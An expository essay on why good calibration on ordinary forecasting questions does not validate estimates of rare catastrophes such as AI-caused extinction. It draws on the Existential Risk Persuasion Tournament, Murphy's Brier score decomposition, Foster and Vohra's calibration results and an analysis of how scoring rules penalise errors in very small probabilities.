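# Why good calibration on frequent questions does not validate estimates of rare catastrophes

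## From a good forecasting record to a trusted extinction estimate

Forecasters can put a probability on almost any future event, from next month's inflation figure to human extinction. When similar events happen often, other people can check how well the probabilities matched the outcomes, and forecasters whose probabilities matched well earn a reputation for accuracy. Nobody can check extinction forecasts this way, because nobody would be left to do it after an extinction. People who want an estimate of extinction risk therefore tend to look for someone with a good record on other questions, and to trust that person's estimate over one from someone without such a record.

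How far to trust a good forecasting record matters because superforecasters and experts give very different estimates of extinction risk. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters, who are generalists with very accurate records on earlier and mostly short-run questions, and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median (middle) estimate of the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among domain experts. For extinction from AI, Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives medians of 0.38% among 88 superforecasters and 3% among 29 AI experts.

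Individual estimates varied more widely than the medians show. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 12% or more and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less, while three quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less. Such figures still circulate in public debate. In 2026 the trade publication IDM, in *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, cited the institute's tournament for a chance near 3%, which is the experts' figure.

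### What the participants did

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the procedure in a podcast interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *#200* (2024). Participants first made forecasts privately, then revised them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, each team saw other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Participants explained their forecasts at every stage, writing more than five million words in total.

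All participants forecast the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100. "Catastrophe" meant the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 people left. The organisers spent about six months on definitions, because earlier estimates of "AI risk" had covered anything from people finding AI annoying to the death of everyone. Participants also answered a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the largest AI training run would cost. Teammates voted on whose explanations had helped most, and the winners got cash. For dates after 2030, the organisers could not wait for outcomes, so they rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring.

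The forecasts changed rather little after all this argument. The experts' estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. That halved the gap in percentage points, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the news of those months might explain the experts' shift just as well as persuasion does. The two groups were closer on catastrophe from any cause, with the experts at 20% and the superforecasters at 9%.

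The two groups agreed almost exactly on extinction from non-human causes, such as an asteroid, which both put at about 0.004% by 2100. Karger attributes this agreement to people having past events to count. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of impacts large enough to cause a global catastrophe. AI offers no comparable series of small cases and no physical model for extrapolating from them. An outsider choosing between 0.38% and 3% therefore has no frequency to look up, and months of argument between informed people did not settle the matter. The outsider can only ask who gave each number and how good they have been at this kind of forecasting.

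### What a good record consists of

A forecaster's track record consists of the dated probabilities they gave to events and the outcomes of those events. It includes only questions whose outcomes are known.

Suppose a forecaster answers ten questions, gives 80% each time, and eight of the ten events happen. On these questions the forecaster has perfect calibration: the stated probability agrees with the observed frequency. The Brier score, the most common summary of such a record, works question by question. It takes the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), squares it, and averages the squares. Here eight differences of 0.2 and two of 0.8 give

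(8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16.

A lower score is better, and zero is perfect. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and answering 100% every time would have scored 0.20. The score depends on both calibration and how well the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones, so a good score is not the same as good calibration.

Superforecasters got their title from scores of this kind. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who was also one of the XPT's organisers, ran a series of government-funded tournaments called the Good Judgment Project, in which volunteers forecast world events such as who would win a foreign election, what the price of gold would be, or whether a certain country would see protests. Most questions had an answer within a year or two, and the organisers worded them so that the outcomes would be indisputable. According to *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty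 Trap* (2024), superforecasters were chosen solely for measured accuracy and make up about 1.5% of a self-selected group of volunteers. The word "superforecaster" therefore refers to a record on short-term, clear, mostly geopolitical questions. It does not imply training in nuclear strategy or machine learning, though some superforecasters may have it.

### The inference in numbered premises

To get from such a record to a trusted extinction estimate takes several steps, which people usually run together.

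1. This person's probabilities matched outcomes on many settled questions.
2. The match shows a skill at assigning probabilities.
3. The skill extends to very small probabilities.
4. The skill extends to events unlike those in the record.
5. So this person's extinction estimate deserves more trust than a rival's.

Karger argued in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris that superforecasters have been accurate on important geopolitical questions, so perhaps outsiders should move towards what superforecasters believe. For the XPT, that means lowering their estimates of extinction risk. But the same reasoning can equally support high estimates. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that several forecasters with outstanding results in recent public contests, including the team Samotsvety and the site Metaculus, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the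 average superforecaster. The reader guessed that there are better forecasters than the superforecasters and that they are more worried, but admitted that the sample was tiny and that social ties among the people in it made the comparison less reliable.

Objections to premise 1 concern the record itself: which questions the forecaster answered, who chose them, and how many were easy.

One objection to Premise 2 is luck. When thousands of people make forecasts, some of the highest scorers will merely have been lucky. This objection is much stronger against someone who won one contest than against superforecasters, since, as Karger notes, research supports the claim that superforecasters stay accurate over time on short-run questions.

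The problem with premise 3 is that forecasting skill has mostly been tested on probabilities far larger than the extinction estimates. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that most evidence about good forecasting comes from questions whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%. In the XPT, the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million, and the AI experts' was 0.02%, or one in 5,000. A good record on elections and gold prices gives little reason to think that a forecaster can distinguish between risks that small.

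A survey the institute ran alongside the tournament shows how unstable estimates of very small probabilities can be. Several hundred members of the public gave a median estimate of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100, between the superforecasters' estimate and the experts'. The institute then showed the same people eight or ten known probabilities of rare events, and their median fell to one in 30 million. When the researchers removed the rarest examples from the list, several respondents picked the lowest number still on it, so the lower estimate is no more trustworthy than the higher one. As of 2024, nobody had repeated the test on superforecasters or experts. Their estimates would probably shift less because they are more used to thinking in probabilities, but nobody knows how much less.

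Narayanan and Kapoor challenge premise 4 with an example. If a forecaster with a superb record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, hardly anyone would revise their view of aliens, because predicting elections has so little to do with predicting alien landings. Hadshar, a member of the XPT's own staff, finds limited evidence that superforecasters' accuracy carries over to technical fields like AI, to long horizons, or to events unlike those they have forecast before. The horizon alone increases from about two years to nearly eighty.

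Premises 3 and 4 can fail separately. Death by lightning is rare (Karger puts an American's chance at around one in 300,000) but familiar, and forecasters can consult statistics on it. A Greek exit from the euro in 2015 was much more likely than one in a million, but no country had ever left. Tetlock recommends handling that kind of novelty by finding a reference class, a set of past cases to compare with the new one. For Greece, he suggested failed negotiations or states withdrawing from international agreements. Extinction is both rare and unfamiliar, so a good forecasting record would have to carry over despite both differences.

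Someone who grants all four premises still has to make the comparison in step 5, where the experts may have a different advantage. If AI is changing so fast that only people at the frontier understand it, the experts' knowledge could outweigh the superforecasters' general skill at estimating probabilities. Neither group is a fair sample of its kind, either. Three superforecasters told Karger they would not take part because they thought the risks negligible, and the most worried experts may have been too busy working on the risks to spend fifty hours forecasting them. Even if step 5 succeeds, it only ranks one estimate above another, and both medians could be far off in the same direction. Karger warns against assuming that the truth lies between them.

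### Where people stand

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that nobody can measure forecasting skill for events like extinction. They accept that track records have been invaluable in geopolitics, so they don't dispute premises 1 and 2. For extinction they see three obstacles: there is no reference class, the event is too rare for ordinary scores to detect large errors in its estimated probability, and the outcome won't be known for decades. Superforecasters might be better at estimating extinction risk, but on this view nobody could find out. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to using such forecasts in research or private decisions. They object to basing public policy on them, because a government that imposes burdens on people owes them reasons, and a forecaster's good record on elections is a poor reason for a policy on extinction.

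A more accommodating position, defended mostly on practical grounds, treats a general record as weak evidence but the best available. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, Clancy (2023) weighed the benefits of faster scientific progress against the added danger of engineered pandemics, which required a probability for those pandemics. Clancy took the XPT's forecasts as the "gold standard" while noting that they could be wrong. But Clancy relied on the whole exercise, including both groups of forecasters, and the results changed a great deal depending on whose forecasts were used. Karger advises running such calculations with each group's numbers and, if the conclusion flips, being less sure of it. That is sensible, but it gives the superforecasters' record no extra weight, so it does not use that record to support their estimate.

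Even people who rate the tournament highly may not change their estimates because of it. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is It So Much to Ask*, describes the XPT as the most rigorous attempt at an aggregate forecast of existential risk. Its author puts the risk of extinction from AI well above the experts' 3% and reports keeping that estimate after reading the results. Keeping it is hard to defend on the "best available" view unless the author has an independent reason for the higher number. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably not find it odd to ignore the medians, but they would also want to know the basis for the higher number.

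The tournament's organisers have held a third view since before the XPT began. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) wrote that ordinary forecasting tournaments are a bad fit for existential risk, because questions that settle quickly have doubtful relevance to extinction, while those that are clearly relevant may take decades to settle or never settle at all. They proposed new kinds of measurement, including scoring forecasters on clusters of early-warning questions, each linked to the long-run danger. They also proposed practice in simulated worlds, to get people used to probabilities below 1%, and measures of how well forecasters predict one another's judgements. They called these last measures a silver standard and wanted to give them credence only where they were statistically shown to be useful, for instance by predicting real outcomes.

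The researchers who ran the XPT are the people best placed to defend the step from a good forecasting record to a trusted extinction estimate, and they do not treat it as established. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, their peer-reviewed account of the tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) acknowledge limits on what even skilled forecasters can do with rare or unprecedented events. They had also hoped that the tournament's short-run questions would help show whose long-run estimates to believe. But according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, accuracy on the first 38 of those questions to resolve had almost no correlation with how much risk a forecaster saw.

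## What calibration and resolution measure in the Brier score

A forecaster can be well calibrated without skill, which weakens premise 2's use of calibration as evidence of skill. Someone who knows only how often a certain kind of event happens can be perfectly calibrated by stating that base rate every time, and a mechanical procedure can become calibrated with no information about the questions at all. The Brier score combines calibration with resolution, the ability to separate likely events from unlikely ones. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into parts, which shows how much each contributes to a forecaster's score.

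### Murphy's decomposition

Take N settled yes-or-no questions and sort them into groups, so that each group holds all the questions to which the forecaster gave the same probability. For group k, let

- pₖ be the probability the forecaster gave,
- nₖ be the number of questions in the group,
- fₖ be the fraction of those nₖ events that happened.

Let b be the base rate, the fraction of all N events that happened, and let y be the outcome of a single question (1 or 0).

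Murphy's own derivation was lengthy, as Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, remarks, but a few lines are enough. Within group k, write the error y − pₖ as (y − fₖ) + (fₖ − pₖ), square it, and average over the group. The cross term disappears, because the outcomes in the group average fₖ and so y − fₖ averages zero. The average of (y − fₖ)² is the variance of a set of ones and zeros, which is fₖ(1 − fₖ). So

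average of (y − pₖ)² in group k = (pₖ − fₖ)² + fₖ(1 − fₖ).

The same algebra works for any fixed number in place of pₖ, including the base rate:

average of (y − b)² in group k = (fₖ − b)² + fₖ(1 − fₖ).

Now average both lines over all the groups, weighting each group by its share of the questions, nₖ/N. The left side of the upper line becomes the Brier score. The left side of the lower line becomes b(1 − b), the variance of all N outcomes. Subtract the lower line from the upper, and fₖ(1 − fₖ) cancels, which leaves

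Brier score = Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − fₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − b)² + b(1 − b)

or, in words,

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the observed frequency in each group of forecasts. Much of the literature confusingly calls this term "reliability", although a larger value means less reliable forecasts. Resolution is the average squared gap between the groups' observed frequencies and the base rate, and higher resolution lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on the questions, so the forecaster cannot change it.

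Siegert shows that each term is also a score or a difference between two scores. Uncertainty is the score from stating the base rate every time. Calibration error is how much the forecaster's score would improve from replacing each stated probability, with hindsight, with the observed frequency in its group. Resolution is how much better those corrected forecasts score than the base rate.

Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to fifty questions, of which 5 happen, and 70% to another fifty, of which 35 happen. Forty of the hundred events happened, so the base rate is 0.4 and the uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Each group's frequency is 0.3 away from the base rate, so the resolution is 0.3² = 0.09. Both stated probabilities match their frequencies exactly, so the calibration error is zero, and the Brier score is 0 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.15. The table compares this forecaster with three others who answered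 the same hundred questions.

| Probabilities for the two groups | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 70% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 40% for everything | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 20% and 60% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 70% and 10% (reversed) | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.51 |

The forecaster who says 40% every time is perfectly calibrated because 40% of the events happen, but these forecasts don't show which events are more likely. The forecaster who says 20% for some questions and 60% for others is far more useful despite being miscalibrated, because those forecasts do separate the more likely events from the less likely ones.

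The last row shows that resolution ignores direction. This forecaster sorted the questions as well as the first one but labelled the groups the wrong way round. In the extreme case, from *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026), a forecaster gives 0% to everything that happens and 100% to everything that doesn't. Resolution is then as high as it can be, but the calibration error and the Brier score are both 1. Resolution therefore measures the information in the forecasts, but a reader may have to reinterpret them to use it.

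Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, describe forecasting as sorting events into bins and labeling each bin with a probability. They argue that expertise shows in the sorting. In their example, it rains every other day. One forecaster correctly alternates between 100% and 0%, while another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25. Labels are also much easier to fix than sorting. Foster and Hart prove that an onlooker can replace each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast, and in the long run this lowers the Brier score by at least the forecaster's calibration error. Bad sorting can't be fixed mechanically like this, because the onlooker would need to know something about the weather.

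### When better forecasts are worse calibrated

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the better-calibrated forecaster has worse resolution. One of 100 cardinals is about to become pope, and forecasters answer one question about each cardinal. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% will be perfectly calibrated, since exactly one of the hundred will become pope. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners and 0.5% to each of the other 95. If a front-runner wins, the observed frequency is 20% in the first group and 0% in the second, so neither forecast matches its group's frequency.

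The Brier scores come out the other way. Giving everybody 1% scores (0.99² + 99 × 0.01²) / 100 = 0.0099. The better-informed forecaster scores

(0.9² + 4 × 0.1² + 95 × 0.005²) / 100 ≈ 0.0085.

In Murphy's terms, this forecaster has a calibration error of about 0.0005 and a resolution of 0.0019, so the gain from sorting is nearly four times the loss from imperfect labels. If an outsider wins instead, the score is about 0.0104, slightly worse than giving everybody 1%. Favoring the front-runners therefore improves the score on average as long as one of them wins more than about 28% of the time, and the forecaster put that chance at 50%.

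The example makes calibration look a little worse than it is, though. Only one cardinal can win, so the frequency among five front-runners must be 0% or 20%, and nobody could have been calibrated at 10% on a single conclave. If one of the five front-runners won in half of a long series of conclaves, the 10% forecasts would be calibrated. Paleka and colleagues note that similar cases arise even when the questions are unrelated. Still, much of the apparent miscalibration here comes from having so few outcomes, which can happen with any small group of forecasts.

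### Calibration without knowledge

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster can be calibrated without even knowing the base rate. They treat forecasting as a repeated game. In each round the forecaster announces a probability, an opponent who wants to ruin the forecaster's calibration decides whether the event happens, and then both see the result.

The opponent can easily keep a forecaster with a fixed rule miscalibrated by making it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. The forecaster can prevent this by choosing forecasts partly at random, provided the opponent must choose the weather before seeing each forecast. Over enough rounds, the average gap between forecasts and observed frequencies then becomes as small as the forecaster likes, whatever the opponent does.

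The later paper *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives a particularly simple version of the procedure, called forecast-hedging. A forecaster who uses only multiples of 10%, for example, keeps a running gap for each one: the number of events that happened after that forecast minus the number the forecast implied. If 8 events happened after ten forecasts of 60%, the gap for 60% is +2. If 6 events happened after ten forecasts of 70%, the gap for 70% is −1. The forecaster then picks the next forecast at random, choosing 60% with probability one third and 70% with probability two thirds. These odds make the two gaps cancel (⅓ × 2 − ⅔ × 1 = 0), so whatever happens next, the new error will on average add almost nothing to the old ones. If some forecast has a gap of exactly zero, the forecaster uses that one. Otherwise there is always a suitable pair of neighbours, because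 the gap is positive at 0% and negative at 100%, so it must change sign somewhere in between. A finer grid of allowed forecasts brings the remaining error closer to zero.

The forecaster never looks at the next question. Foster and Hart say "backcasting" would be a better name for this than forecasting, since it only tidies up the past record. If the next question were whether humanity would go extinct within a year, the forecaster would answer 60% or 70%, and their long-run calibration would hardly suffer.

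The result requires the forecaster to learn each outcome before making the next forecast, choose from a limited set of probabilities so that each can build up a record, and hide the random pick until the outcome is fixed. Good calibration can also take a very large number of questions. The classical guarantee, which *Efficient Sequential Calibration* (2026) reviews, is that the total calibration error after T questions, measured as the plain gap without squaring, grows no faster than T to the power 2/3. The limit on the average error per question then shrinks like one over the cube root of T, so cutting it to a tenth takes a thousand times as many questions. Researchers have recently improved this rate slightly, and have shown that no procedure can do better than a power of about 0.544 against the worst opponent. Even at that power, cutting the average error to a tenth would take some 150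 times as many questions.

*Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) surveys stricter tests meant to catch the ignorant forecaster, such as checking calibration separately on days that follow two dry days. Most of them fail. A randomising forecaster can stay calibrated on every subsequence that a computer program could pick out. The economist Alvaro Sandroni proved more generally that if a test gives a verdict after a fixed number of rounds and almost always passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, then a forecaster who knows nothing can pass it too. One way around this is to use a test that the ignorant forecaster could pass only by solving a computational problem believed to be infeasible. Another is to compare forecasters with each other.

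### What this implies about human forecasters

Calibration alone is therefore weak evidence of knowledge. In their paper on forecast-hedging, Foster and Hart suggest that because calibration is easy to achieve, it may be less surprising that the superforecasters and the election site FiveThirtyEight are well calibrated. They don't think these forecasters consciously hedge in this way, but say it might be worth checking whether current errors tend to offset past ones.

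The theorem doesn't show that good human forecasters are faking their calibration. Tournament questions often stay open for months and overlap, so forecasters have to answer many of them before learning how earlier ones turned out, which the procedure doesn't allow. More importantly, the theorem doesn't guarantee any resolution. A forecaster can only get a much better Brier score than others on the same questions by sorting those questions better or by making smaller calibration errors. Premise 2 is therefore fairly well supported for superforecasters, as long as it rests on their Brier scores and concerns questions like the ones they answered. A calibration chart alone would support it much less.

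Even a Brier score has to be compared with another forecaster's. If every event is a fair coin toss, nobody can expect to score better than 0.25, which is also the score of someone who knows nothing and says 50% to everything. Foster and Vohra conclude in their survey that scores of this type are good for comparing two forecasters but cannot certify one forecaster alone, because nobody knows in advance how predictable the events are.

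Calibration is still useful. In an example from the forecast-hedging paper, a traveller arrives in an unfamiliar city and hears "70% chance of rain". If the local forecasts are calibrated, the traveller can decide straight away whether to take an umbrella, but otherwise has to find out first what "70%" means there. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) states the benefit precisely: people who act on calibrated forecasts as if they were true probabilities will not, in the long run, regret doing so. Governments would like to use extinction estimates this way, by putting them into cost-benefit calculations. But the guarantee depends on using each forecast value many times and seeing the outcomes. Someone who wants to correct a 3% estimate of extinction can only look at what happened after other forecasts of 3%. This assumes that the forecaster's errors about extinction resemble their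 errors about elections or gold prices, which is premise 4.

### Rare events nearly vanish from the score

To see how the decomposition treats small probabilities, suppose the forecaster who gave 10% and 70% to two groups of fifty questions, and was right about both, also gives 1% to each of 1,000 other questions. If only one of those 1,000 events happens when the forecaster expected ten, the 1% forecasts were ten times too high.

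The squared gap in the new group is (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081. The group holds 1,000 of the 1,100 questions, so it contributes

(1,000/1,100) × 0.000081 ≈ 0.00007

to the calibration error, which was zero before. The overall Brier score is 0.01462, and with the right label of 0.1% it would have been 0.01454. (Both figures are far below the original 0.15 because the added questions are so easy.) A tenfold error on a thousand questions costs about as much as saying 74% instead of 70% on fifty.

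Distinguishing the more likely rare events from the less likely ones also barely improves the Brier score. Suppose a rival forecaster correctly picks out 100 of the thousand questions as the dangerous ones, gives them 1% and gives the other 900 zero, and the single event falls among the 100. The rival's score is only 0.000009 better than if they had given 0.1% to all thousand. An overall Brier score is therefore nearly the same whether a forecaster is very good or very bad at judging rare events, so it gives almost no support to premise 3, that the skill extends to very small probabilities. The logarithmic score is more sensitive to errors of this kind.

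### Why calibration charts miss it too

A calibration chart plots observed frequency against stated probability. Forecasters use many different probabilities, so analysts put similar ones into one bin. Without bins, if every forecast in a record had a different probability, each group would contain a single question, and its observed frequency could only be 0 or 1. Resolution would then equal uncertainty, and the formula would count the whole score as calibration error, making the breakdown useless.

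Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe show in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* that Murphy's formula is exact only when all the forecasts in a bin are the same. Otherwise it needs two more terms, one for how much the forecasts vary within each bin and one for how much that variation follows the outcomes. In their test on forecasts of Pacific sea temperatures, with 4,928 outcomes, the sum of the usual three terms overstated the true score by up to 25% when there were few bins. The estimated calibration error also depends on the method. For 27 yearly forecasts of whether the European summer would be warmer than the previous one, Siegert estimated a calibration error of about 0.022 with five bins and 0.010 with a smooth curve instead of bins.

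For rare events, the width of the lowest bin matters most. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (Foster, 1999) reports that psychologists usually use ten equal bins, the lowest running from 0 to 10%. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) uses five bins as an illustration, the lowest running from 0 to 20%. A lowest bin of 0 to 5% would be narrow by these standards.

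The thousand 1% forecasts fall in that 0 to 5% bin. If the chart plots the average forecast in each bin, their point sits at 1% across and 0.1% up, which is 0.9 percentage points below the diagonal, or less than a millimetre on a chart ten centimetres tall. If the chart plots the middle of the bin instead, the point sits at 2.5% across and 0.1% up, and a forecaster who had correctly said 0.1% would get the same point.

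Errors inside a wide bin can also cancel. Say someone gives 0.1% to 900 events, of which 9 happen, and 9% to another 100, of which 1 happens. The 0.1% forecasts were ten times too low and the 9% forecasts nine times too high. But in a bin from 0 to 10%, the average forecast is 0.99% and the observed frequency is 1%, so the chart shows almost perfect calibration.

The XPT's estimates lie in this region. The two groups' medians for extinction from AI ran from one in a million to 3%, and a chart with a lowest bin of 0 to 5% puts them all in that bin. Even a large record at higher probabilities doesn't test estimates this low. FiveThirtyEight had made 107,962 forecasts in its 10% bin by June 2019, and 9% of those events happened. That is excellent calibration at 10%, but it provides no evidence about calibration at 0.1%.

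In the example with the thousand questions, anyone could have found the error in the record by looking at the 1% forecasts separately, since only one event occurred where the forecaster expected ten.

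## How scoring rules treat errors in very small probabilities

In the example with a thousand 1% forecasts, a tenfold error changed the Brier score by about half a percent. Other scores are more sensitive to such errors. If we assume we know the true probability of an event, we can compare scores by calculating how much a forecaster's expected score worsens when they state a different probability.

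### The expected cost of a wrong probability

Let p be the true probability and q the stated one. The forecaster's Brier score is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't, so on average it is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Someone who knew p and stated it would average p(1 − p), so the error itself costs (q − p)².

The logarithmic score is −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. Subtracting the average score of someone who states p leaves

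p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Both costs are zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so under either score forecasters do best by stating the probability they believe. Scores with this property are called proper.

| Stated probability | True probability | Expected cost, Brier | Expected cost, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
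| 60% | 50% | 0.01 | 0.020 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.0095 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.036 |

Under the Brier score, stating a probability of 1% when the true value is 0.01%, an error by a factor of a hundred, raises the expected penalty by about a hundredth as much as saying 60% about a fair coin toss. Stating 0.01% when the true value is 1% raises it by the same amount. Under the logarithmic score, compared with the coin-toss error, the overestimate raises the expected penalty by about half as much and the underestimate by nearly twice as much.

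MacKay interprets these logarithmic penalties in terms of betting. If a bookmaker sets odds from the wrong probability and a gambler who knows the right one bets the best possible fraction of their bank each time, the divergence is the average growth per bet in the logarithm of the gambler's bank. If the bookmaker bases the odds on 1% for an event whose probability is 0.01%, the bank grows by about 1% per bet. If the bookmaker uses 0.01% for a 1% event, it grows by almost 4%.

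The asymmetry comes from how the two errors add up over many questions. A forecaster who says 1% loses 0.01 relative to one who says 0.01% each time nothing happens, and gains ln 100, or about 4.6, when the event occurs. If the true probability is 0.01%, that gain comes on average once in 10,000 questions and hardly offsets the losses. If the true probability is 1%, it comes on average once in 100 questions, and the forecaster who said 0.01% falls far behind.

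The logarithmic score also limits the penalty for an overestimate. A forecaster who says 1% for an impossible event loses only 0.01005 per question, so when the stated figure is 1%, the penalty for a millionfold overestimate is barely larger than for a hundredfold one. The penalty for an underestimate has no limit, and it is infinite if the forecaster says 0% and the event happens.

Even under the logarithmic rule, the expected penalties are small for the probabilities on which the XPT's participants disagreed. If the superforecasters' estimate of one in a million for extinction from AI by 2030 were right, stating the experts' one in 5,000 would add about 0.0002 to the expected penalty. If the experts were right, stating the superforecasters' estimate would add about 0.0009. Under the Brier rule, the increase would be 0.00000004 in either case.

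### Decision thresholds

Suppose a precaution costs a thousandth of the loss it would prevent. It is worth taking if the probability of the loss is above 0.1%, which is the threshold for this decision. Someone who hears a forecast of 1% will take the precaution, and someone who hears 0.01% won't. The difference between the forecasts wouldn't matter if the threshold were 30%, because both would lead to the same choice.

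In *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989), the statistician M. J. Schervish showed that, under some technical conditions, every proper score for yes-or-no questions is a weighted average of the losses from such decisions at all thresholds between 0 and 1. Proper scores differ only in the weights they give each threshold. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility*, gives the example of a person who thinks rain has a 30% chance. This person may later have to decide whether to take an umbrella, drive instead of walking, or accept a bet, and doesn't yet know which. On this view, the value of the 30% estimate is its average value over the decisions it might guide, so the right score depends on which decisions the person expects to face.

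The Brier and logarithmic scores both follow from a short calculation. At threshold c, let a needless precaution cost c and a missed event cost 1 − c, which makes the precaution worthwhile exactly when the probability is above c. If the forecast is q and the event doesn't happen, people took needless precautions at every threshold below q. If the event does happen, people with thresholds above q missed it. Weighting all thresholds equally and adding up the costs gives

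- ∫₀^q c dc = q²/2 if the event doesn't happen,
- ∫_q^1 (1 − c) dc = (1 − q)²/2 if it does.

Doubling both integrals gives the Brier score. With a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)) instead of equal weights, the original integrals equal −ln(1 − q) and −ln q, which give the logarithmic score. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) derives the Brier score this way and gives the corresponding weights for the logarithmic score.

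A wrong forecast only changes decisions whose thresholds lie between the true probability and the stated one. Forecasting 1% for an event with a true probability of 0.01% therefore matters only at thresholds between those two values, which carry about 1% of the Brier score's total weight. The average loss from a wrong decision there is also small. It equals c − p, where c is the threshold and p is the true probability, so it is always less than 0.01. Because both the weight and the losses are small, the error adds only about 0.0001 to the expected Brier score.

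The logarithmic score gives thresholds from 0.01% to 1% about as much total weight as thresholds from 1% to 50%. Its weights also explain the asymmetry in the table. The wrong decisions with the largest losses have thresholds near the stated 1% when a forecaster overestimates, but near 0.01% when a forecaster underestimates, where the weight is about a hundred times greater.

### Can a score penalise overestimates of rare events?

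Narayanan and Kapoor claim in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no scoring rule adequately penalises forecasters who overestimate rare events. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability, and G does the same except that G never reports less than 1%.

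G's caution barely worsens its scores. On questions with a true probability under 1%, G loses an average of 0.0025 under the logarithmic score and 0.00003 under the Brier score. Only one question in a hundred is this improbable, so the average losses over the whole record are a hundred times smaller, and telling F from G would take a very large number of outcomes.

But G's errors are mostly mild. For half of the events under 1%, the true probability is above 0.5%, so G's estimate is less than double the right one. Only one question in 10,000 is about an event with a probability of 0.01% or less, where G's estimate is too high by a factor of at least 100. The example confirms that an ordinary record reveals little about how someone handles rare events, but it doesn't show that every scoring rule would penalize large overestimates only slightly on a record made up of rare events.

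A proper score that heavily penalises errors in very small probabilities is easy to construct. One example gives threshold c a weight of c^(−3/2), which grows even faster than the logarithmic weight as c approaches zero. If the forecast is q, the score is 2√q if the event doesn't happen and 2√q + 2/√q − 4 if it does. If the true probability is p, the expected score is 2√q + p(2/√q − 4), which is lowest at q = p, so the score is proper. Forecasting 60% for a 50% event adds 0.012 to the expected score, while forecasting 1% for a 0.01% event adds 0.16, about fourteen times as much.

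The heavier penalty for overestimates also gives a single rare event more influence on the comparison between forecasters. If a 0.01% event does happen, the forecaster who correctly said 0.01% receives a penalty of 196, while the one who said 1% receives only 16. That one event cancels the better forecaster's advantage from about a thousand questions on which nothing happened, compared with about 460 under the logarithmic score. However heavily a score penalizes overestimates, the number of events stays the same, and with few events luck can decide which forecaster scores better.

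So Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is right for the Brier score and for records that consist mainly of ordinary questions. It is too strong as a claim about all scoring rules, unless "adequately" means "enough to be detected in a realistic number of outcomes".

### What an uncertain forecaster should report

They also claim that, because scoring rules can penalize underestimates so much more than overestimates, a forecaster who has only a range in mind should rationally report the higher end of it. If so, published estimates of extinction risk would be too high even when the forecasters were trying to score well.

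Take a forecaster who thinks the probability of some event is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%. The chance that it happens is then

½ × 0.01% + ½ × 1% = 0.505%.

If a forecaster thinks an event's probability is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%, their actual probability for the event is the mean, 0.505%, and every proper score rewards reporting it. The average score for any report depends on the two possibilities only through their mean, so the best report is the same as if the forecaster were certain of 0.505%. This is true under both the Brier score and the logarithmic score, even though the logarithmic score is asymmetric. Under the logarithmic score, reporting 1% would worsen the average score by 0.0015, and reporting 0.01% would worsen it by 0.015.

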